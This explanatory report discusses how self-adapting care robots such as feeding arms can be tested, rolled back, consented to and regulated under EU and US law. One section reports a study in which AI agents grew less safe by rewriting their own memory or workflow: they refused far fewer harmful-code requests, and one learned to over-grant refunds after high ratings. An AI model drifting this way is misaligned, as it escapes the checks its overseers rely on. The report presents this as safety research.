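The maker also has to keep an honest record of how the budget is used. Failed attempts count against it as well as accepted ones, and the maker has to reserve each share before seeing any results. Restarting the count each product year would void the lifetime guarantee. No update may alter the software that runs the tests and keeps the count.

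The practical benefit of the budget is less clear. Wu and colleagues simulated 2,000 series of 40 proposed changes to a numerical program. When changes were only screened quickly on eight tasks, 76.5 per cent of the series accepted at least one change that brought no improvement. With the budget, none did, but testing took about nine times as many evaluations. An ordinary 5 per cent test of each change also accepted no such changes and used slightly fewer evaluations than the budget, so in this case most of the benefit came from testing each change properly.

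Over a long series, the shares can become so small that almost no update passes, which statisticians call "alpha-death". Feng and colleagues avoid this by limiting errors within a moving window, so that a share becomes available again once the test that used it is far enough in the past. In their simulations, the expected number of bad approvals was at most 0.2 in any window of 15 time steps. With monthly updates, that would allow a bad approval about every six years. This may be acceptable if a bad update makes the robot sometimes drop peas, but it is too often if a bad update could make someone choke.

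A follow-up study, *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020), points out that these budgets limit the rate of wrong approvals only if the data come from the same distribution throughout. That assumption fails for a person with a progressive disease, because their data change as the disease advances.

The risk of injury has to be added up separately. Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Who Improves the Robot?*, add up the risk of physical harm in each round, including trials of versions that the maker later rejects. If each of 24 monthly versions has at most a 0.5 per cent chance of injuring the person while in use, the chance of an injury over two years could be as high as 12 per cent, not counting trials. That risk may be unacceptable even if every approval was correct.

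### Forgetting how to react to a cough

A neural network can lose an old skill while learning a new one, because training adjusts the same weights for both. Researchers call this *catastrophic forgetting*. Skills the robot rarely uses are especially easy to lose, since the new training data may contain few examples of them.

Suppose a feeding arm pulls back if the person coughs as it approaches, which happens, say, once in 200 mouthfuls. The maker retrains it to feed faster, using recordings of quick, trouble-free meals.

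| | Old version | Retrained version |
|---|---|---|
| Bites not delivered, per 1,000 mouthfuls | 80 | 50 |
| Coughs that the arm ignores | 1% | 30% |
| Ignored coughs in a year, at 90 mouthfuls a day | 1 or 2 | 49 |

In a test of 1,000 ordinary mouthfuls, the person would cough about five times, and the retrained arm would fail to respond to one or two of those coughs. It would also deliver 30 more bites, which would raise its overall score. The maker would then release an arm that is faster but, about once a week, keeps moving towards a person who is coughing.

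A *protected set* is the list of abilities and limits that no adaptation may make worse. If the reaction to coughing is on the list, the maker has to test it separately. If the arm reacts to 59 coughs in a row, the maker can be 95 per cent confident that it ignores fewer than one in 20. Waiting for 59 coughs at real meals would take about 131 days, but a mannequin that jerks its head and plays recorded coughs could produce them in 20 minutes. The retrained arm would almost never pass this test. The old arm would pass only 55 per cent of the time, so a sensible maker would test with more coughs and allow a few misses.

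The recordings have to resemble the person's own cough. Someone with weak chest muscles may cough almost silently, and an arm that reacts perfectly to loud coughs could fail to react to that person's every time.

Giving each protected ability a fixed minimum is also safer than requiring each version to match the last. A matching requirement would need some margin for error, so each version could be slightly worse than the one before, and these small losses could add up (bio-creep).

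A maker can reduce forgetting by mixing old recordings of coughs into the new training data. But Zhou and colleagues cite simulated experiments in which reducing forgetting did not reliably keep the robot safe, so the separate test is still necessary. In those experiments, stronger penalties for unsafe behaviour sometimes made the robot worse at its task.

### Five layers for a robot that changes itself

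Nguyen and colleagues propose five layers of protection in their 2026 survey of self-evolving humanoids. An update has to pass the first four in order, starting with the one that takes the fewest resources to run. The fifth applies throughout the process and remains available after the robot adopts the update.

| Layer | What it does | What exists so far |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on step size | Rejects updates that change the robot too much at once | Humanoids that keep learned motion close to a trusted controller |
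| Check in simulation | Tries the update in a simulator or learned world model | Both are in use, but are only as good as their model of the robot |
| No loss on a protected set | Rejects updates that weaken a listed ability | No known humanoid enforces it |
| Check against intent | Compares the robot's new goals with what its user and operator want | Training from human feedback exists, but people may never see goals that a robot writes for itself |
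| Human control | Lets people pause changes, roll them back and lock critical parts | Software guards for AI agents; a version that checks a robot's updates is a proposal |

The evidence for the first layer is fairly good but indirect. In one experiment, a humanoid crossed a 20-centimetre-wide beam 20 times without falling, because a simple planner chose its footholds and the learned part only adjusted them. This supports using a trusted reference during motion, but it does not show that limiting each update keeps a robot safe over many updates. If a feeding arm may get up to 10 per cent faster with each update, eight updates can more than double its speed. The arm also needs a limit on how much it can differ in total from a thoroughly tested version.

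Robot research has something close to the protected set. Zhou and colleagues describe two systems, RPG and HarnessPAI, that repeat earlier tasks before accepting a change, to check that the robot can still do them. These checks cover tasks the robot has already completed, so they would protect its ability to pick up a potato wedge, but they would protect its reaction to a cough only if someone had made that reaction one of the tasks.

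The main obstacle is deciding what belongs on the list. An engineer can include the cough, the emergency stop and the force limit, but may not know that one care recipient signals distress by closing her eyes. Nguyen and colleagues also point out that a robot has to forget some things, such as the length of a fork the family has thrown away. So people must be able to revise the list, but the robot's own updates must not change it.

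To track a robot over its lifetime, Nguyen and colleagues suggest a *safety-regression rate*, the share of versions that fall outside the permitted region:

σ(T) = (number of versions outside the region) / T

where T is the number of versions so far. If three of 60 versions broke a protected limit, the rate is 5 per cent. The measure is easy to understand, but a version that ran for an hour counts as much as one that ran for three months. For a care robot, it would be more informative to count the meals served by faulty versions and to report the severity of each fault. No benchmark yet measures this rate for humanoids.

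### Software agents that became less safe

The best evidence that a system can become less safe by changing itself comes from software. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) tested AI agents (programs that use a language model to carry out tasks) that could change their own network weights, memory, tools or workflow. The researchers call the harmful results *misevolution*.

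Saved memory alone was enough to make one coding agent less safe. The agent worked through a standard set of programming problems three times and saved the strategies it had used. With those strategies, it refused 54.4 per cent of requests for harmful code, down from 99.4 per cent, although its network had not changed. Another agent optimised its workflow for coding over 20 rounds, and its refusals fell from 36.3 to 5.6 per cent. The new workflow looked harmless, since it only produced three answers and chose one, but it tended to choose the most detailed answer, which was often the most dangerous.

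How quickly safety declined depended on what changed. When a language model trained itself for 200 steps, with a safety test every ten, its safety fell gradually. A customer-service agent with a memory stayed stable for 50 rounds but abruptly became unsafe by round 60. Between those rounds, it granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, and afterwards it gave refunds too freely.

A monthly safety test could catch a gradual decline early. After a sudden decline, a feeding robot that saves a memory after every meal could serve up to 90 meals before the next test. Each new memory therefore needs its own check before the robot uses it.

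Simple remedies helped only partly. When Shao and colleagues told the coding agent to treat its memories as references and make its own decisions, its refusal rate recovered to 66.9 per cent. Brief safety training after self-training raised one model's share of safe answers from 59.5 to 62.75 per cent, still below its level before self-training.

These rates are weak evidence of how care robots would behave. None of the agents had a body, and refusing to write harmful code is very different from stopping when someone coughs. The researchers also wrote some of the misleading memories, so those tests show what can happen but not how often it would. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better.

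The mechanism applies better to robots, because a robot can also learn from a measure of success that leaves out safety. If a feeding robot records that the person praised its quickest meals, it may start to shorten the pauses for swallowing. A fixed filter can still limit the robot's speed and force, a protection that the agents in the software study lacked. Nguyen and colleagues add drift in the robot's body to that study's four ways of becoming unsafe, because a wrong model of the body undermines every check that relies on it.

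### The same network, a different motion

To know what changed between two versions of a robot, it is not enough to compare their neural networks. Many networks produce numbers on a standard scale, and a small configuration file converts them into physical movements:

movement = low + z × (high − low)

Here z is the network's output, and the file supplies the low and high values for each direction of movement. Suppose a network outputs 0.8 for a fork's approach speed. With a range of 0 to 10 centimetres per second, the fork moves at 8. If someone installs a file from a similar robot with a range of 0 to 25, the fork moves at 20, but a comparison of the two networks would find no difference.

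Tai (2026), in *Same Weights, Different Robot*, tested this kind of mistake by replaying recorded robot movements in a simulator. He kept the standardised numbers and starting positions the same and swapped only the file, using files from closely related sets of tasks. In one set, the robot completed all 28 tasks with the correct file but only two with one of the wrong files. In another set, success fell from 26 out of 26 to none. Moving the values a quarter of the way towards those in the wrong file cut the number of successes in the first set from 28 to 17.

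The experiment measured failed tasks, not injuries, and involved no physical robot. The recordings also could not adjust to errors, whereas a network with camera input might correct some of the error or make it worse. Still, the mistake is easy to prevent, because software can calculate how far a new file would shift the movements before the robot moves.

Tai lists what a version record should contain so that a robot with the same record moves in the same way:

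- the network, identified by a *hash*, a short code calculated from a file that changes if the file does
- the conversion file, also with its hash, and which directions of movement it applies to
- whether commands give absolute positions or changes in position, and which value closes the gripper
- how often the robot receives commands, how long it holds each one, and how it carries out several sent together
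- how the software prepares camera images, which way up the camera is, and which readings from the robot's body it uses.

A care robot's record would need more, because people change the robot in other ways. It should include the behaviour trees and settings, the gesture programs, the stored memories, the length of the fork and the limits in the safety filter. It should also identify the tests that this exact combination passed and describe the person's condition at the time, which is needed to tell later whether the tests still apply.

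### Which old evidence still counts

Repeating every test after every change would be safest, but it would make small improvements too expensive. Old evidence is still valid if the change has not affected anything it depended on. Zhou and colleagues set out what to check again after different kinds of change to a robot. For a feeding arm, their approach could work like this:

| What changed | Evidence that can usually stay | What to check again |
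|---|---|---|
| The network | Strength of the breakaway fork, proof of the speed limit | Protected abilities, ordinary meals, failure alarms |
| The fork or a worn joint | Tests of how the software interprets requests | Position of the tip, stopping distance, force on the mouth |
| The cough detector | Accuracy of the arm's movements | Missed coughs, delay, whether the arm can still retract in time |
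| The person's swallowing or movement | Mechanical tests | Every limit based on the person, including the pause between bites |

Some systems do part of this automatically. According to Zhou and colleagues, KnowBody stops using any rule that depends on an outdated estimate of the robot's body until it has retested the rule. This is a good approach for care robots if they can still help in the meantime. If fitting a new fork suspended every feeding rule at lunchtime, someone else would have to feed the person.

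If a feeding robot's safety filter corrected the policy every few minutes, a year of meals without injuries is evidence about the policy and the filter together, and does not show that the policy would be safe with a weaker filter. The log should therefore record the policy's commands as well as what the arm did.

Test recordings also become less useful as they are reused. If engineers retrain the arm repeatedly until it passes a test on the same 59 recorded coughs, it may learn those recordings and still miss a new cough. For the final test, they need either fresh recordings or a statistical correction for the repeated use of the old ones.

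### Going back to an earlier version

A *rollback* returns the robot to an earlier version known to be safe. It is easiest when changes sit in small, separate parts, such as a setting or an add-on module, because the maker can then remove one faulty part without undoing everything else. Nguyen and colleagues find that recent robots increasingly keep changes in separate parts like these.

But a rollback restores only software. Zhou and colleagues note that restoring an old policy cannot repair a mechanical fault. A rollback also can't restore the person's earlier health. Suppose that in spring a feeding arm left 35 seconds between mouthfuls. By autumn the person needs 40 seconds to swallow, and a new version leaves 45. If the new version develops a fault and the robot returns to the spring version, it will bring food five seconds too soon, even though the spring version once passed every test.

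One way to prevent this is to store the person's limits separately from the software, so that a rollback leaves the 40-second minimum in place. The old software must also be able to apply the minimum, and a version written before it existed might ignore it. The maker should therefore check regularly that the stored version follows the person's current limits, before a rollback is urgently needed.

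People's habits change too, so an earlier version that was safe may not be safe to restore. Suppose a feeding robot treated any open mouth as a signal to approach, which was safe when a man ate silently with his carer at the table. He then spends three months with a newer version that approaches only when he holds his mouth open for a long time, and he starts talking freely between bites. After a rollback, the fork could move towards him in the middle of a sentence. His carer may also have started leaving the room during meals because the newer version retracts by itself.

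A rollback is therefore another adaptation and needs its own pre-execution check. In an emergency there may be no time for that check, so the robot should first enter a suitable fallback state and call the carer, who can finish the meal by hand. The robot can return to the old version before the next meal, once somebody has explained the difference to the person and let them try the signal without a fork in the gripper. If the person has dementia and can't remember the explanation, the carer will have to stay for more than the first meal.

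## Who may approve a change, and when the robot must be assessed again

An adaptation can pass every check and still be unwelcome. A feeding arm could serve meals faster without breaking any limit, but the person it feeds may prefer to eat slowly. At home, the care recipient, relatives and carers have to decide whether such a change is welcome. The law deals mainly with the maker and with when an outside body must reassess the robot.

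### Who may change, pause or undo

European machinery law does not specify who in a household may change a care robot. A reasonable approach is to leave each decision to someone with the relevant knowledge, and also to require the agreement of the person the robot could injure.

| Change | Who should make it | Whose agreement it needs |
|---|---|---|
| A preference within the person's limits, such as which food comes first | Care recipient or carer | Care recipient |
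| A limit based on health, such as the minimum pause for swallowing | A clinician who knows the person | Care recipient |
| A new tool, such as a longer fork | Carer, using a part the maker has approved | Care recipient |
| A retrained network or a new safety filter | Maker | Care recipient, before installation |
| A change that the robot has learned by itself | Whoever could make the same change by hand | Care recipient |

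The care recipient's agreement matters most when a carer makes the change. A faster robot arm helps a care worker who has three people to feed before the end of a shift, but the person being fed bears the risk of choking. The robot should therefore tell the care recipient what has changed and who changed it, and give them a way to refuse it.

Anyone in the room should be able to pause the robot, including a visitor who has never used it. If the fallback state is safe, a needless pause usually wastes a few minutes. Undoing a change takes more care than pausing. A care recipient should be able to reverse a preference at once, but a carer who finds the pause for swallowing tedious should not be able to remove it.

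Makers can change robots remotely, so a household could find at breakfast that its robot behaves differently from the day before. The maker should announce ordinary updates beforehand and let people postpone them. If it has to disable a dangerous function immediately, it should warn the household that someone will need to feed the user by hand.

### Consent when the person has dementia

A person can consent to a change only if they understand what will be different and are free to refuse. Dementia does not automatically take away the ability to consent. The Mental Capacity Act 2005, which covers England and Wales, is a useful model because it treats each decision separately. A man with dementia might be able to choose between a fork and a spoon, but not to judge whether a network should learn from recordings of his meals. Under the Act, a person lacks capacity for a decision if an impairment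 of the mind or brain leaves them unable to understand the relevant information, retain it, weigh it or communicate a choice. Someone who can retain the information only briefly may still be able to decide.

A robot may keep an adaptation after the person has forgotten agreeing to it. Suppose a man who is fed by a robotic arm agrees on Monday that it may approach without waiting for him to open his mouth. By Thursday he has forgotten, and the fork startles him. His consent may have been valid, but the behaviour is new to him at every meal. The arm could begin each meal by slowly approaching with an empty spoon, and treat a closed mouth or a turned head as a refusal.

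If he cannot make the decision, someone else must make it in his best interests. The Act requires that person to consider his past and present wishes and whether a less restrictive option would do. While he still had capacity, he may have given a relative legal authority to decide for him. Even then, the relative's agreement to a new feeding routine is a poor reason to keep feeding him while he is turning away. The committee that oversees the United Nations disability convention goes further than the Act and wants states to replace decisions made on a person's behalf with support for the person's own decisions.

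People in the early stages of dementia can record which changes they would accept later. For example, someone might welcome a robot that learns to give better reminders but never want its camera in the bathroom.

### Control over one's own risk

People without disabilities decide for themselves whether to eat quickly, alone or while laughing. In 1972 the American disability advocate Robert Perske argued for the "dignity of risk", the idea that protecting disabled people from all ordinary risks denies them a normal life. Care recipients also know things that designers do not, such as how close a fork must come for them to eat comfortably.

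There are still several reasons to limit which changes a person may approve. A person can usually judge whether a fork feels too close, but not whether a new setting doubles the chance of choking. Speech recognition may misinterpret a command, so the robot may make a change that nobody chose. A person may also accept a dangerous setting only because the alternative is to wait two hours for a carer, in which case improving staffing would be a better solution than speeding up the arm. The change may also put other people at risk, such as a grandchild who plays near the robot's wheels.

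Care recipients have the strongest case for controlling the robot's behaviour when they bear the risk and understand it. The software should ask for confirmation to guard against misheard commands, but it should not block informed choices. Someone who wants the robot to bring the fork closer than the standard limit allows should be able to have this after talking to a clinician and trying it with a carer present. If nobody could lift the limit, the person's choice would depend on what the designer thought an average user needed.

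### What the Machinery Regulation requires

European law allows less freedom in such choices. *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, applies from 20 January 2027. It covers most powered machines with moving parts, but may not cover some care robots. A domestic robot might instead count as a household appliance under the rules for electrical or radio equipment, as a washing machine with Wi-Fi does. If a robot is a medical device, the more specific medical-device rules apply instead for the risks they cover.

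The Regulation adds requirements for machines with "self-evolving behaviour" that can operate with varying levels of autonomy:

- The maker's risk assessment must include hazards that it can foresee, at the time of sale, from the way it intends the behaviour to evolve.
- The robot must not act outside its defined task and movement space. A feeding arm that learned by itself to feed a second person at the table would break this rule.
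- People must be able to correct the robot at all times to keep it safe.
- If software performs a safety function, the robot must record data on its safety-related decisions and keep them for a year.
- Where relevant, the robot must respond suitably to people's words, gestures and expressions, and tell them comprehensibly what it is about to do and why.

Every machine must also log the safety software installed after sale and keep the log for five years after each upload. It must collect evidence of changes to its software or configuration, which would provide part of the version record described earlier.

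For all control systems, the maker must also set the limits of the safety functions in its risk assessment. Neither the machine nor its operators may change settings or rules in ways that could lead to a hazardous situation, even while the machine is learning. FEAST's fixed ranges follow the same idea. But the rule has no exception for a care recipient who understands a risk and accepts it. If the maker wants to let some people have the robot bring a fork closer, it must assess that option in advance and provide any protection the option requires.

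### When an outside assessor is compulsory

For most machinery, the maker carries out the *conformity assessment*, which shows that a product meets the legal requirements. But products in the categories listed in Part A of the Regulation's Annex I require a *notified body*, an independent organisation that a member state has designated for this work, as the Machinery Expert Group (2026) restated in draft minutes of its April meeting. Two of these categories cover safety components sold separately and systems built into a machine, when they have self-evolving behaviour based on machine learning and perform a safety function.

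A *safety function* is a function designed to remove or reduce a risk, and whose failure could increase that risk. A learned detector that makes the arm retract when someone coughs would qualify. The network that moves the fork towards the face might not, if other parts of the robot provide the protection. The maker could then retrain that network every month without an outside assessor ever reviewing it.

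The European Union justifies outside assessment in the recitals, the law's opening explanation, on the grounds that these systems depend heavily on data and are hard to inspect. That reasoning is sound, but it applies almost as well to the network that moves the fork. When a learned safety system is built into a machine, the notified body assesses only that system, so the maker still has to test it together with the rest of the arm.

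It is still unclear whether a network counts as self-evolving if its weights stay fixed after delivery. Intertek (2025), which tests and certifies products, argues that it does because the network learned its behaviour. The recitals exclude software that is "incapable of learning or evolving" and programmed only to carry out certain automated functions. A fixed network can't learn further, but nobody programmed its behaviour in the ordinary sense. The term "self-evolving" better fits a robot that changes after delivery, and Intertek has a commercial interest in a broad reading. Official guidance may settle this, but IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* reports that in October 2026 the drafting group had not fully approved its text on AI safety functions.

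Makers of these systems can choose among three procedures, and the choice affects how they handle updates:

- The notified body examines a representative product, and the maker then checks that the others match it. A change that could affect compliance needs the notified body's further approval.
- The notified body approves and monitors the maker's quality system for design, production and testing. This suits a maker that updates its robots often.
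- The notified body examines one individual machine. This could suit a robot that an engineer has built around one person's body, but would be expensive for thousands of robots.

### What counts as a substantial modification

After sale, a *substantial modification* requires a new conformity assessment. Under the Machinery Regulation, a physical or digital change is substantial only if all of the following are true:

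- The maker did not foresee or plan it.
- It affects safety by creating a new hazard or increasing an existing risk.
- It requires either new guards or protective devices that involve altering the safety control system, or extra measures to keep the machine stable or strong enough.

| Change | Did the maker plan it? | What protection does it need? | Substantial? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A carer raises the speed within the permitted range | Yes | None | No |
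| The maker installs a retrained network that it planned for at the start | Yes | Already provided | No |
| A care home adapts a fetching robot to help people stand | No | A heavier base to stop it tipping over | Yes |
| The robot learns to skip the open-mouth signal | No | Restoring the signal | Probably not |

The last row shows a weakness in the definition. If the robot skips the signal, someone could choke, but the change probably doesn't count as substantial because restoring the signal needs no new protective device. The robot would still break the rule against dangerous changes to settings, and the maker would have to correct the fault, but the definition would not require a new assessment.

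Changes the maker planned are also exempt from reassessment, so a maker might be tempted to describe its plans as broadly as possible. But according to the recitals, the original risk assessment should cover foreseen software updates. If the plan is only that "the arm will learn to feed people better", the maker has nothing specific to assess.

Anyone who substantially modifies a machine takes on the maker's legal duties, including the new assessment. This would apply to the care home in the table. A non-professional user who modifies their own machine for their own use is exempt, so a care recipient could, without taking on these duties, remove a limit that the maker was not allowed to make adjustable.

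It is less clear whether a daughter who modifies her father's robot is exempt, because he, not she, owns and uses the robot. Guidance on substantial modification was making "slow progress" in April 2026, according to the Machinery Regulation Editorial Group's *Status report following Editorial Group meeting on 09.04.2026* (2026).

### Machinery and the amended AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 has separate requirements for "high-risk" AI. AI in a product is high-risk if it is either a safety component or the product itself, and the law on that kind of product requires a third-party assessment. A learned cough detector could therefore have come under both the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation.

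The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which took effect on 27 July 2026, largely removes this overlap by moving machinery from Section A to Section B of the AI Act's Annex I. The Act's high-risk requirements apply directly to products in Section A, but apply to those in Section B mainly through the laws specific to each type of product.

The European Commission must add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. These must reflect the AI Act's rules on risk management, data, documentation, human oversight, accuracy, robustness, quality management, keeping logs, monitoring products after sale and reporting serious incidents. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) points out that the practical effect will depend on what the Commission writes.

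Learning robots will still be regulated in the meantime, because the Machinery Regulation's own requirements apply from January 2027. Until standards on AI exist under that Regulation, makers may use those written for the AI Act. But *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) reports that most of those standards were still working drafts in early 2026.

### A feeding-speed module that learns

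The 2026 amendment also narrows what counts as a safety component. Under Recital 7, AI has a safety function only if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. AI meant solely for user assistance, convenience or efficiency does not qualify.

Suppose a feeding arm includes a module that learns how fast someone likes to eat. It starts with 45 seconds between mouthfuls and shortens the gap by one second after every meal without a complaint. The person needs 40 seconds to swallow and cannot easily complain. After six meals, or two days, the gap is 39 seconds.

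The amended definition in the Act covers any component whose failure or malfunction endangers health and safety, even if it has no safety function. A module that can bring food before someone has swallowed seems to fit. The maker could describe the module as a convenience, which under recital 7 would have no safety function, but a recital can only help to interpret the definition and cannot remove part of it. The maker could also argue that the module is working as designed when it shortens the gap, so nothing has malfunctioned. That argument would be weak if the maker knew that users might be unable to complain.

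The Machinery Regulation uses a different definition, under which the learned module's need for assessment by a notified body depends on the rest of the arm. Choking is a foreseeable hazard, so the maker has to protect against it. If a fixed timer prevents any gap between mouthfuls shorter than 40 seconds, the timer performs the safety function. The timer cannot learn, so it does not need this assessment, and the module can adjust the gap above 40 seconds. If only the learned module keeps the gap long enough, it performs the safety function and a notified body has to assess it.

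Makers therefore have a good legal reason to put limits in simple, fixed software. They also cannot avoid assessment just by calling the module a convenience, because they would still have to show what prevents choking.

### Changes decided in advance

The AI Act requires a new conformity assessment for any substantial modification of a high-risk system. For systems that continue to learn after sale, a change does not count as substantial if the provider "pre-determined" it at the first assessment and described it, including its effect on performance, in the technical documentation.

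Learning within narrow bounds can plausibly qualify. A provider could specify that a learned pause will stay between 40 and 60 seconds and change by no more than two seconds per meal. An assessor could then test the arm at both ends of that range. A system that learns whatever makes its user happiest cannot qualify, because nobody can describe the changes or their effects beforehand.

Retraining a network falls between these cases. The provider cannot predict the new weights, but it can set the training procedure, the tests and the minimum performance in advance. The exemption mentions changes in performance as well as changes to the system, which supports accepting such a plan, but it does not specify how precisely the provider must describe the new behaviour. Nannini and colleagues conclude that high-risk AI agents cannot currently meet the Act's requirements if their behaviour drifts in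 ways that nobody can trace. They were writing about software agents, but an untraceable change in a care robot would be at least as hard to defend.

The exemption may not apply to machinery. The 2026 amendment lists the AI Act provisions that the Commission must reflect in machinery law, but the list omits the provision containing this exemption. Unless the Commission adds it, machinery makers will have to rely on the Machinery Regulation's own exception for changes they foresaw or planned.

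The AI Act still applies directly to some care robots. Medical devices remain in Section A, so the high-risk rules will cover a medical robot's AI from 2 August 2028 if medical-device law requires a third-party assessment and the other conditions are met. The AI in a feeding arm of the lowest-risk class will not be high-risk on this ground, because the maker can normally certify such a device without a third party. The Act separately classes some uses of AI as high-risk in any product. For example, a companion robot that infers a resident's emotions from their face would come under the high-risk rules from 2 December 2027.

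The high-risk rules also exempt systems already on the market, unless their design changes significantly after August 2028. If a maker sells the first medical robot of a model in July 2028, it can keep selling identical ones without meeting the new requirements. The amendment does not specify whether a change that the robot learned by itself counts as a design change.

### Change plans in the United States

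The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can approve a medical device maker's future changes in advance. Congress gave it this power in December 2022. If the FDA authorises a *predetermined change control plan* along with the device, the maker can make the planned changes without a new submission for each one.

The FDA finalised its guidance on such plans for AI software in December 2024 and reissued it in August 2025. A plan has three parts, which a maker of a feeding robot could write as follows:

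| Part of the plan | Example |
|---|---|
| Description of the changes | Retrain the mouth detector twice a year to recognise smaller mouth openings |
| Method for making and testing them | Which recordings to collect, how to retrain, which tests the new version must pass, and how to install it and tell users |
| Assessment of benefits and risks | Fewer missed bites, but possibly more approaches while the person is talking |

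The guidance allows for changes that software makes automatically and for changes that differ between patients or sites, so it suits personal adaptation better than a rule that every robot must behave identically. But the changes must be specific, and the maker must be able to test them. The device must also keep its intended use, so a plan for a feeding arm could not turn it into a robot that lifts people out of bed.

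An FDA reviewer reads the plan before the maker can rely on it, which is stricter than the EU's approach to ordinary machinery. Under the EU's Machinery Regulation, a maker that assesses its own robot also decides which changes it has foreseen, and an authority might not look at that decision until something goes wrong.

The FDA route covers only some care robots. A robot is a medical device only if its maker intends it for a medical purpose, such as treating a disease or compensating for a disability. A general household robot that can bring an old person water is probably not one. The FDA also puts many simple aids for eating and dressing in its lowest-risk class and exempts them from review before sale. If a feeding arm falls into that category, its maker has no submission to attach a plan to.

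A learning arm could lose this exemption if it uses fundamentally different technology from existing aids or has a different intended use. The maker of an exempt device must still control and document design changes if software runs the device. Powered leg exoskeletons are in a higher class and need FDA clearance, so their makers can use change plans.

### ISO 13482 and its editions

European makers often show that a machine is safe by following a *harmonised standard*, one the Commission has cited in the EU's Official Journal. *Standards and Safety* (2026) explains that a machine built to such a standard gets a presumption of conformity, meaning authorities presume it meets the legal requirements the standard covers.

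ISO 13482 is the obvious standard for care robots, but recent papers cite different editions of it. *Embodied AI* (2025) cites a 2025 edition, which covers service robots in personal and professional settings. *ARC-2*, a proposal from November 2026, still cites the 2014 edition, which covers personal care robots. A maker would have to check ISO's catalogue to find out which edition is current.

Under European law, a newer edition of the standard gives no presumption of conformity until the Commission cites it, even if ISO has withdrawn the old one. The Commission cited the 2014 edition under the old Machinery Directive. CECE's *Machinery Expert Group (MEG)* reports that the Commission wants to carry most existing harmonised standards over to the new Regulation. As of April 2026, the Commission had not published its first decision doing so.

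Neither edition seems to solve the problem of robots that learn. The 2014 edition requires makers to keep the risk from a robot's wrong autonomous decisions acceptable, but it does not apply to robots that are medical devices. *Embodied AI* describes the 2025 edition as emphasising reliable sensors, the handling of uncertainty, and checking decisions with more than one kind of sensor. These measures would help a robot detect that a face has moved, but they do not establish when a retrained robot needs new tests. Nguyen and colleagues find that robot safety standards in general assume fixed behaviour and give no clear way to recertify a robot as it changes.

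### Safety cases that change with the robot

A *safety case* is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. For a feeding arm, the main claim might be that it can safely feed Mrs Jones at her kitchen table. Supporting claims would cover force, choking and head movement, each with its own evidence and assumptions.

A safety case written once would soon be out of date for a robot that changes. Engineers have therefore proposed *dynamic safety cases*, which link each claim to data from use and to the changes that could undermine it. Suppose the claim about choking depends on a 40-second pause, a working timer and a swallowing assessment from the last six months:

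1. The maker proposes an update that replaces the timer's software.
2. The safety case marks the evidence about the timer as out of date. The evidence about the breakaway fork remains valid.
3. The maker tests the new timer on Mrs Jones's arm and adds the result.
4. A named person confirms that the main claim still holds, and the robot can use the update.

The same process should start when the swallowing assessment expires, even if nobody has changed the robot. A clinician then has to renew the assessment or set a longer pause. This is an advantage over legal rules that apply only when the machine changes.

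The ARC proposals of 2026 are meant to make this kind of continuing approval practical. *ARC-2* proposes keeping a robot compliant by managing "deltas", the differences between one version and the next. The earlier *ARC* describes digital credentials for robots, which an authorised body could issue, suspend or revoke. A household could then check whether a robot's approval was still valid.

*ARC* leaves open who would run the system, and suggests private bodies, consortia, national regulators or some combination. It also describes itself as a proposal for testing and comment, and no regulator yet recognises it as a way to comply with the law. Someone would also have to pay for the checks. If every small request took a week and incurred a fee, families would probably stop asking for useful changes or make them without approval. Changes within tested limits should therefore need no new approval.

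### Who is liable for a learned behaviour

European law partly settles who is responsible when a robot injures someone through behaviour it developed itself, although Nguyen and colleagues consider it unclear whether this should be the manufacturer, the operator or the learning mechanism. The learning mechanism cannot pay compensation, because it is not a legal person and has no money.

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive covers products, including software, that go on the market or into service after 9 December 2026. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the maker was careless. A court deciding whether a robot is defective must consider the effect of the robot's ability to keep learning after sale.

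A manufacturer can normally avoid liability by showing that a defect probably arose after the product left its control. That defence fails if the defect comes from software or updates that the manufacturer still controls, or from its failure to supply an update needed for safety. According to the directive's recitals, a manufacturer that designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour also remains liable for harm.

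Suppose a daughter speeds up her father's feeding arm within the permitted range, and a defective cough detector then fails to stop it. The maker is liable to the father for the full damage, even though the daughter's action contributed. If the father was at fault, a court may reduce his compensation. A care home that ignored a warning or fitted a forbidden fork could also be liable under national negligence law. In the United States, these questions fall mainly under state law on negligence and defective products.

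It may be hard to prove what a robot had learned by the day of an accident. The directive lets courts order a maker to disclose evidence, and requires them to presume a defect if the maker refuses. But the Machinery Regulation requires robots to store data on safety-related decisions for only one year, while an injured person generally has three years to bring a claim. So a family that suspects a learned behaviour caused an injury should ask the maker straight away to preserve the records.
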